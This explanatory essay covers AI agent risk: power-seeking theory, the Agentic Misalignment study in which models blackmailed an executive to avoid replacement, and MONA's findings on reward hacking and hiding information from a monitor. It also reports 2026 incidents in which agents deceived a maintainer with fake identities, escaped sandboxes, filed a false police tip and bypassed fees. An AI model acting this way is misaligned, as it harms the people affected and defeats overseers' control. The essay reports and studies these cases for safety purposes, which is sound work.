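The theorem covers only agents that act perfectly in finite environments. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power in their sense takes power away from others.

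### Whether trained goals resemble random draws

Gallow grants that it is fair to object that developers don't choose goals at random, but he examines what would follow if they did. Even with random goals, he finds only three tendencies: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a later paper, disputes the second, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require a system to keep its goals.

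Gallow's third tendency is similar to the result about the two doors, but he denies that it amounts to self-preservation. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Most of the possible plans begin with roulette, because only that option leads to further choices, so an agent with random desires would probably choose it.

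The main objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) is the one Gallow set aside: the theorem has no term for training, so it leaves out how an agent came by its values, which is what matters. Thorstad supposes that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list means that most ways of reassigning the numbers would make him a criminal, but he is no more dangerous than before.

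Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, where the left leads only to shutdown and the right leads to three other outcomes. In this invented example, training makes the agent accept shutdown 99 times in 100, and in the remaining case its goal is equally likely to favour any of the four outcomes. The chance that it resists shutdown is then 1 per cent of 3/4, or 0.75 per cent. With 100 outcomes behind the right door, it is 0.99 per cent. The number of options hardly matters, and the risk depends almost entirely on how reliable the training is. If training worked only half the time, the two figures would be 37.5 and 49.5 per cent.

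Thorstad also questions how outcomes are counted, using an example that replaces the single shutdown outcome with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. The theorem then favours entering Dreamland over staying in the world. If that seems absurd, because a sensible agent would regard counting sheep as much the same as being off, then the original count was no better guide to how an agent would treat shutdown. This objection seems to me the harder one to answer, because the number of outcomes an option leads to depends partly on how they are described.

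Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replied to earlier versions of both critics' work with a partial defence. He argues that power is useful for most goals in a sense that can be made precise, but that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power until we know something about its goals. The idea therefore predicts little in many ordinary situations, though it predicts more for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. Tarsney adds that the worry still applies when goals come from training, because it requires only that developers can't be very confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency to seek power. He is unsure whether that confidence will be difficult to achieve. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends convergence without assuming any distribution over goals, concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of a pull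 without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Thorstad offers some evidence that training goes well. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a question about its conduct may differ from what it does in the middle of a task.

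*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers as e-mail agents in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model's instructions gave it the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness. The company's e-mails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon with a system that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

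Anthropic then varied the two pressures separately. No model resorted to blackmail when there was neither a goal conflict nor a threat of replacement. A goal conflict alone was enough to make some models leak confidential documents to a competitor. A threat of replacement alone was also enough for some models, even when the new system would pursue the same goal.

The instrumental argument does not explain that last result well. If the successor will do the same job, replacement barely sets back the goal, so an agent that cared only about American industry should have accepted it. The models may instead have been continuing a story in the way such stories usually go, or acting on a habit of self-protection learned from human writing. Either would be dangerous in an agent with access to real e-mail, and neither would disappear if the clinic gave its agent a narrower goal. The experiment also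 does not directly test narrower goals, since its main comparisons changed whether goals conflicted, not how broad they were.

The scenarios were artificial, as Anthropic acknowledged. They left the model few other ways to avoid replacement and made the compromising e-mail almost impossible for it to miss. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it stated that it was being tested. Anthropic knew of no such case in actual use. Direct instructions not to endanger people or exploit personal information reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it. These rates come from models from the first half of 2025 and are a poor guide to newer ones. Agents have since bypassed obstacles on the live internet, which provides evidence from less contrived settings.

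### Choosing at random among good options

A developer who cannot verify a system's goal can drop the goal, as LawZero hopes to, or limit how hard the system pursues it. A system that seeks the highest possible score will find whatever its designers forgot to include in the score. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), gives MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor's example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. To limit how hard a system pursues its goal, Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which chooses at random from the better actions people ordinarily take.

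Suppose the clinic lists 10,000 ways in which its receptionists might plausibly handle a week's bookings, and ranks them by how full they leave the appointment book. A maximiser takes the top plan. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks at random from the top hundredth, which is 100 plans. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 plans would be disastrous, so a plan picked at random from the whole list is disastrous with probability 0.001. At worst, all 10 are among the top 100, and the quantilizer picks one of them with probability 0.1. If a disastrous plan ranks first, as triple-booking every doctor well might, the maximiser is certain to pick it.

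The general rule follows in the same way. The quantilizer can make any plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was before, so for any cost *c* that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}[c]$$

Nobody has to know what the harm is or put it into the score. This is an advantage over most methods, which protect only against harms that somebody thought of.

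However, a quantilizer can't do much better than people do in their good attempts. If one in a million ordinary attempts produces a brilliant timetable, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks one at most once in 10,000 tries. A smaller *q* makes a brilliant timetable more likely but weakens the guarantee. At *q* = 0.0001, the limit on the chance of disaster in the clinic's example becomes 10, which guarantees nothing because a probability never exceeds 1.

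Repetition also weakens the guarantee. Ten separate choices, each with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, give a 65 per cent chance of at least one. If the system quantilizes each step of a plan instead of the whole plan, a dangerous two-step sequence can become 1/*q*² times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour, which is 10,000 times for *q* = 0.01. The ordinary behaviour must also be safe, which is plausible for a receptionist's bookings, but the idea of ordinary behaviour means little for jobs that no person has ever done.

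### Rewarding one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its actions and adding up the rewards over a whole task. The system can therefore learn to take an early action that brings no reward itself but makes later rewards easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this "multi-step reward hacking" when the system does it in a way its designers would reject. The paper's method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", leaves later rewards out of the calculation. It scores each action only by its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task.

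Say the clinic's agent first decides which complaints to log and then earns points for each logged complaint it resolves. With invented scores:

| First step | Approval | Points later | Ordinary total | MONA's score for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log every complaint | 8 | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| Log only the easy ones | 4 | 10 | 14 | 4 |

Ordinary training favours hiding the hard complaints, whereas MONA favours logging them all. The overseer only needs to prefer a complete log, and doesn't have to detect that complaints are being hidden.

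Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so its measured score was high while its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the score was lower and the code was better. The size of the difference may not carry over to normal use, because the researchers had instructed the model to behave like a bad programmer at the start to leave room for improvement.

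In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way never mentioned nationality but still used it in its decisions by conveying it through the tone of the rewritten text, which made the same finances sound healthy for a Welsh applicant and worrying for an English one. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions. The monitor mattered less than one might expect, since the ordinarily trained model still hid the nationality in a run where the researchers accidentally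 rewarded mentioning it.

The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent pushed a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it detected a box going in. Agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to block the camera with one box and score twice, while agents trained one step at a time did not. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval scores less accurate, the agents with the shortest horizon became worse at the task. A somewhat longer horizon restored their performance, and they still did not learn to block the camera.

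The protection depends on what approval is based on. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on outcomes, by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and scoring its decision, the hidden use of nationality returned. To keep the protection, an overseer has to judge whether a step looks sensible without seeing how it turns out. Many businesses would find that hard to accept, because they pay for results.

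MONA also does not stop a model from gaming its reward within a single action. The model can still earn approval by flattering its overseer, or write code that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers. MONA does not remove goals that a model had already learned elsewhere. It also prevents a model from learning good strategies that an overseer would not expect, as well as bad ones. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move, so a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough, and intend it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

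### Charging for side effects

An impact penalty leaves the goal in place and subtracts points for changing the world more than the task requires. The difficulty is to measure change without listing everything that might matter. In attainable utility preservation, a version that Alexander Turner developed with other colleagues, the measure is the agent's own ability to reach a set of other goals, which may be arbitrary. An action *a* scores

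$$R(a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(a) - Q_i(\varnothing)\big|$$

where *R* is the benefit for the task, $Q_i(a)$ is how well the agent could do at another goal *i* after the action, and $Q_i(\varnothing)$ is how well it could do after doing nothing. Breaking a vase costs points because it closes off options. So does acquiring a password, because the formula charges for gains in ability as well as losses. It therefore pushes directly against the pull towards the door with more outcomes behind it.

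Everything depends on λ, the price of impact. Suppose a patient asks the clinic's agent for an earlier appointment, and the average change in ability is 1 for moving one booking and 20 for obtaining an administrator's login and rearranging the week. With invented benefits of 10 and 14, the scores are:

| Action | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move one booking | 9.9 | 9.5 | −2 |
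| Get the login, rearrange the week | 12 | 4 | −226 |

With the lowest penalty the agent still takes the login, and with the highest it does nothing. A developer cannot calculate the right penalty in advance, so they would have to start with a high one and lower it until the agent became useful. This assumes that useful behaviour appears before harmful behaviour does.

The penalty also applies equally to changes that people want. If a burst pipe closes half the clinic's rooms, staff may need the whole week rearranged, but at λ = 0.5 the agent would move only one booking.

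## Giving agents access to the live internet

Removing a system's internet connection limits what it can do to pursue its goal but doesn't change the goal, whereas approval scores and impact penalties change how it pursues that goal. Several incidents in 2026 showed what agents do with internet access, and by October both Anthropic and OpenAI had cut off live access in parts of their own work.

A live connection gives an agent very broad access, because websites accept information as well as supply it. If the clinic let its agent look up a pharmacy's opening hours on the open web, the agent could also fill in the pharmacy's contact form, place an order or write to a stranger. In the worst case, the agent could do anything a public website lets a visitor do, and some things the site's owner never meant to allow.

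### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The best-documented case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, on a simulated network. To compare a new network with an existing one, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs across the two.

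AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet, which they needed to download tools. To measure the most the models could do, it also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the runs (about 8 per cent) took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other 2 in a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5:

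| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The worst case involved an open-source project, meaning software to which anyone can propose changes, and an agent that proposed a change containing malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change.

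The agent also sent messages and files to real people to get them to run malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

All seven models had the same kind of connection and five never behaved this way, so access alone did not produce the behaviour. But those five models averaged fewer than nine runs each, and nine runs without the behaviour are compatible with a true rate as high as 28 per cent. The runs were also not independent, because some agents built on what others had left, and most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The 8 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what another 122 runs would produce.

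Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that they did it to complete the task. Deceiving a stranger could help even with a goal as narrow as finding one piece of data. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions wrongly implied that no solution existed within the intended limits, which may have encouraged agents to look outside them. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

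AISI cannot yet say when the agents' behaviour reflected an understanding that the people were real, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. This matters for judging what the models would do knowingly, but the maintainer had to deal with the malicious code either way.

The connection in this case also allowed more than its purpose required. AISI wanted the agents to download tools, which might have required access only to the sites that supply them. Many of these tools are on GitHub, where the agent approached the maintainer, so the controls would also have had to block posts and messages while allowing downloads. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into this kind of test. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run.

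### Agents that developers meant to keep offline

AISI chose to connect its agents to the internet, but OpenAI's agents have reached it without the company intending them to. In July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). They also reportedly hacked an Australian government website, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

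The Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own hacking tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. The review had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four.

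Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that no model had decided to break out. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that Claude would knowingly attack a real company, but much stronger evidence that internet access matters, because the same behaviour in a properly sealed test would have damaged only a simulation.

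They also show that deciding to withhold access is not enough. Anthropic had decided that these agents should be offline, but a setup error left them online, and nobody noticed for months. Similarly, a clinic that has checked that its agent's login gives only narrow access has to check again whenever somebody changes the software.

In a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic blamed the models' reasoning and their "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task", as well as the faulty setup. Better training might have prevented some of the attacks even with the connection in place.

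Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 47,000, whereas AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 1 run in 12. AISI's rate is nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's, but the two measure different things. Anthropic counted successful intrusions and treated attacks on one company in four separate runs as a single incident, while AISI also counted failed attempts. Anthropic's 141,006 runs include every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, while AISI gave all its agents a connection and set them a hard task.

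### Anthropic's October review

Hacking tests are unusual tasks in which agents are supposed to attack something. Anthropic's next review, published in October, covered more ordinary tasks. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude models interacted with outside websites, including several run by US federal, state and local agencies, in ways Anthropic had not intended.

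Some of the cases were plain mistakes. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had instructions to stop before the final step of another form, but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

In other cases a model worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server to finish a calculation after the university's public analysis tool returned an error. Mythos 5 twice obtained public data without paying the fee a government body charged for it.

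In one case, on 18 July, Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. It had reached a page about the homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip claimed that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

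The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the department's crime centre. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the department called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal and much less serious than that of the hacking incidents. That seems fair given what happened, but a detective who took the tip seriously could have lost days or questioned an innocent person.

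The October cases are better evidence than the hacking tests that an agent can cause harm on the internet without a hostile goal. Filling in a form is routine office work, and the false tip took very little skill. AISI's results don't establish whether the missing filters were to blame, but a filter designed to stop cyberattacks probably would not have caught an invented witness statement.

Anthropic responded by extending an earlier cutoff of live internet access to all its internal evaluations. This would have stopped the false tip, but one of the two cases of unpaid data would still have happened, because a company researcher was using Mythos 5 for internal work at the time, outside any evaluation. The government form case also suggests that giving an agent a practice copy of a site protects the real site only if the agent cannot reach the real one.

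### The missing controlled experiment

Nobody in these cases randomly assigned agents to work with or without a live connection. The most direct effect of removing the connection is clear without an experiment, because an agent with no route to the outside world cannot send a tip to the police. But an experiment could measure how often connected agents do harm, how much of that harm other safeguards would prevent, and how much less useful work agents do without the connection.

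Such an experiment might test the same models on the same tasks with the live web, with approved sites only, and with a stored copy of the web. Half the runs with each kind of access would keep the usual safeguards. AISI's evaluation could not separate the effect of its open connection from that of its missing filters, because it differed from public use in both.

The number of runs would also matter. A failure rate of 8 per cent would very probably show up within 36 runs, but a rate of 1 in 47,000 would need about 141,000 runs to be as likely to show up. An experiment of ordinary size would miss harms that rare, even though a company that runs millions of tasks would see them regularly.

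To find rare harms, developers therefore have to search the records of past runs, as Anthropic did. They find only what they think to look for, and they can't calculate how often a harm occurs unless they know the total number of runs. The false police tip would suggest a much higher rate if it came from a thousand form-filling tasks than if it came from ten million.

### OpenAI's stored copy of the web

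OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October 2026, describes a more lasting response. OpenAI had replaced its frontier (most advanced) models' live internet access during training with an "offline world" of saved and indexed web pages.

Agents can still practise many skills in an environment that uses stored web pages. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), they have web browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, and they can learn to browse, search and use applications. They can communicate only with approved agents. Forms they submit on stored pages never reach the organisations those pages belong to.

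The offline world was already in use before the announcement, and a model had found a way out of it to the internet on 20 September. OpenAI paused frontier training until 1 October. It then set teams of its own agents to attack the offline world and report its weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use without OpenAI's monitors detecting them, but they found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI used these findings to strengthen its defences.

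TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation infeasible because some monitoring and testing depend on outside connections. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication (checking who may use a system), including some that help people supervise the agents. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the red-teaming agents found weaknesses in almost every one of these services and gained limited forms of internet access through them.

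Researchers need to reach the system too. In UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026), an anonymous OpenAI security engineer explains that thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test training environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, says in the same article that full separation would mean moving research teams into the data centres. He doubts that the gain in security would justify the cost to a company that did this alone.

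A few barriers separate OpenAI's models from the live internet, and how well those barriers hold depends partly on how good the models are at finding faults in them. OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get past them, but accepts that more powerful models may find unknown weaknesses. Using its strongest models as attackers is a sensible way to look for such weaknesses early, but it gives less assurance that the barriers will hold against the next model, which may be better at finding weaknesses than any of the attackers.

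OpenAI says it will keep blocking access until it has adequate safeguards against unreleased models taking unapproved actions online. It based the decision on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. OpenAI has some control over the first two, but the third depends on how well millions of other people's websites resist attack. The condition, if applied strictly, could keep live access blocked for many years. But it sets no threshold that an outsider could check, so OpenAI could also decide fairly soon that its safeguards were adequate.

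OpenAI had not announced a return to live access by 18 November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published that day, still lists sandboxes (isolated software environments) as the way to contain models during research. The restriction on live access applies to training and does not stop customers' agents from using the live web.

### Delays and less realistic practice

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Many other jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research given priority.

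Monitoring also required ongoing computing power, estimated at roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models used. The September pause then delayed frontier training by another 11 days. These figures cover the whole effort to secure OpenAI's research, so they don't show how much computing power or time removing live internet access alone would take.

Keeping agents off the live internet also makes their practice less realistic. An agent can practise finding information on stored pages, but those pages do not respond as a live site does. On a real booking site, another patient may take an appointment before the agent can book it, and the agent has to notice and choose another. Developers can build working imitations of some sites, but these include only the complications the developers think of. OpenAI says that its models do not need the live internet for training or for most testing.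 UNN, drawing on TechCrunch, reports that nobody yet knows how well offline training works compared with practice on the open web.

If the copy of the web used in training leaves out something important, an agent may first encounter it while working for a customer. The agent would then make its mistakes on real websites instead of in training, and many copies of the agent might make them at once. A developer could reduce this risk by having the agent practice briefly on the live web before release, under close supervision and only on sites whose owners have agreed.

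AISI faces a similar choice, because a test on an unrealistic network may miss what a capable attacker could do. It plans to tighten its controls while keeping tests as realistic as it can, and its testers now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

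## Permissions for agents at work

Administrators of ordinary software have long had to justify the access they give a program, as AISI's testers now do. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote the classic statement of this rule, called least privilege, in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers. They applied it to users as well as programs, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors.

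The rule suits programs whose jobs don't change. A payroll program reads the same staff records every month, so an administrator can list the access it needs once and refuse everything else. An agent told to "sort out the overdue invoices" might need a contract, a delivery note or an e-mail from March, and nobody knows which until the agent has started. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It reports that when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stopped work by itself, it did so to request missing credentials or access in about 12 per cent of cases.

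A company can isolate an agent from everything it might damage, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that someone must then reconfigure the isolation for each new capability. Many users grant broad access instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

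Agents can also seek more access than a task needs. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check blocked the attempt.

### Context, then access, then permissions

Stix and colleagues recommend deciding an agent's deployment context, meaning what it is for and where it will run, before deciding its access or permissions. They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably cause severe harm and complexity and lack of time could let the failure spread before anyone stopped it. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

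If the deployment goes ahead, whoever runs the system checks whether it needs each access channel and what harm that channel could allow, then uses permissions to narrow the channels that remain.

Suppose a wholesaler receives 600 supplier invoices a month and wants an agent to check them against orders and prepare the payments. The context is not high-stakes, since the worst likely outcome is a loss of money. But the accounts feed the firm's tax return, so one wrong entry could cause others, and Stix and colleagues advise looking for such chains of failure even in ordinary deployments. The firm might decide on access as follows:

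| Access | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Granted | The task starts there |
| Read orders and delivery records | Granted, read-only | The agent must check that the goods arrived |
| Enter invoices in the accounts | Granted, as drafts | Staff can correct a draft |
| Write to suppliers | Subject to approval | A message could disclose prices or admit a debt |
| Release payments | Subject to approval | The bank may be unable to recover the money |
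| Change a supplier's bank details | Refused | An employee confirms changes by phone |
| Read payroll and customer records | Refused | No invoice requires them |
| Browse the open web | Refused | Staff can look up new suppliers |
| Create accounts or change its own permissions | Refused | Either could undo the other limits |

Stix and colleagues want people to repeat the assessment at set intervals and whenever the risks change. For example, the wholesaler might later let the same agent place orders, while still requiring approval to release payments. The agent could then create an order by mistake and match an invoice to it, so the check against orders would no longer protect the firm from paying for goods that nobody wanted.

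### Five roles for the user

The wholesaler also has to decide how much its staff will take part in the work. The five user roles from Feng and colleagues would work like this for an invoice clerk:

| User's role | How the clerk and the agent divide the work |
|---|---|
| Operator | The clerk processes the invoices and asks the agent for help, such as finding an order |
| Collaborator | They split the invoices between them, and the clerk can take over the agent's share at any time |
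| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the clerk for advice on matters such as disputed deliveries |
| Approver | The agent turns to the clerk only when it is stuck or needs consent for a listed action |
| Observer | The clerk can read a log and press an emergency stop |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision because the model, its tools and the accounts it works in could be identical in all five rows. They propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent operates. Testers would find that level by running the agent alone, then gradually adding help from a user until it passed. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools.

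Anthropic's data fit this view. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 per cent of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes. The growth was smooth, but Anthropic would have expected it to jump with each new model if autonomy depended only on capability.

But users, as well as developers, decide how much autonomy an agent has. Anthropic describes autonomy as the joint result of the model, the product and the user, and a user who switches off approval prompts can go from approver to observer. Feng and colleagues also warn that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval poses similar risks to one that can do so without approval. The value of requiring approval therefore depends largely on whether the approver would ever refuse.

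### What restricted access costs

Limits on access can also prevent an agent from finishing its work. One well-studied limit concerns text from outsiders. A language model may treat a sentence in a supplier's invoice as an instruction, even though the firm meant it only as data. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection. CaMeL, a design published in 2025, protects an agent by separating the planning from the reading. With invoices, it would work roughly like this:

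1. One model sees the clerk's request and a description of the tools, but no invoices. It writes a short program that fetches the invoices, extracts each total, compares it with the order and lists the matches for payment.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoices and supplies the totals.
3. Other software runs the program and records where each value came from. It can enforce rules about those values, such as a ban on sending private data to someone with no right to it.

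An invoice can still state a false total, or lead the program down a path it already contains. It cannot add a step.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with and without CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegated work to four others. On average, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points, or about 24 of the 112 tasks. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reduction was 13.4 points, or about 15 tasks.

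When several agents work together, protecting each one separately is not enough, because one agent's data can become part of another's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore built an extended version that sends instructions and data through separate channels. This lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than 1 point for the two strongest models.

Part of the loss arises because the planning model has to write its program before the data is read. If an invoice shows one total before a discount and another after it, an ordinary agent can look at both and adjust its plan, but a program that expects one total may fail. The researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance to get reasonable results. They also ran the tests without rules about where data could go, so a firm that added such rules would probably see more tasks fail.

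The researchers measured the benefit on a separate set of tests containing hostile text, with 949 trials for each model and setting. Attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of trials without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with it and none with the extended version. The benefit varied greatly between models. Without CaMeL, 36.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, which gained most, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. A firm using GPT-5.5 with CaMeL would therefore have completed fewer tasks for no measured gain in security. Leaving the model unprotected for that reason would still be risky, because other researchers who adapted their attacks to the model have succeeded against every frontier model they tested.

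Under strict rules, an agent that has read untrusted text may be unable to do anything sensitive for the rest of its task. Newer designs try to restore some of that ability. *APPA* (2026) moves the reading into a confined branch that can return only answers of a fixed form. Its utility scores ranged from 64.2 to 91 per cent. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.2 per cent.

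A firm can also decide in advance when less trusted data may influence a protected decision, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls endorsement. The wholesaler's phone call to confirm new bank details is an example. How much utility these restrictions remove also depends on how a firm arranges its agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an analysis that used no language model, found smaller losses in systems whose agents had more connections to one another.

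### Whether people notice what they approve

The wholesaler relies on human approval for messages and payments. Feng and colleagues worry that an approver may lose interest and approve requests without reviewing them. Claude Code provides unusually detailed evidence on this, because for a long time it asked by default before running a command or changing a file.

In Anthropic's study from February 2026, people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By their 750th session, they did so in over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (continuous stretches of work), compared with 5 per cent for users with about 10 sessions.

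Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users trust the agent more and supervise it differently, intervening when something goes wrong instead of checking every step. Its internal records fit that interpretation. From August to December 2025, its employees' interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

There are other explanations for the extra interruptions. Users who have switched approvals off can't object by refusing a command, so they can only interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder work, which needs more input. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

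Users most often interrupted Claude to supply technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Anthropic lists five reasons, which cover about two thirds of interruptions, and none is specifically about stopping a dangerous action. The interruptions show that experienced users pay attention to the quality of the work, but not that they would notice a harmful command.

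People may approve an agent's requests out of habit, having already approved so many, rather than because the agent has earned their trust. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users accept 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of habit, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would accept nearly all of them too.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

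The decline is consistent with habituation, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. It is more worrying that testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands before they had seen many prompts, so fatigue cannot be the main reason they missed them. Perhaps they did not understand the commands, or cared less because the project wasn't theirs. A programmer protecting their own work might do better.

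Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing these prompts with an automated check for most subscribers, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. People refused only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have blocked 943.

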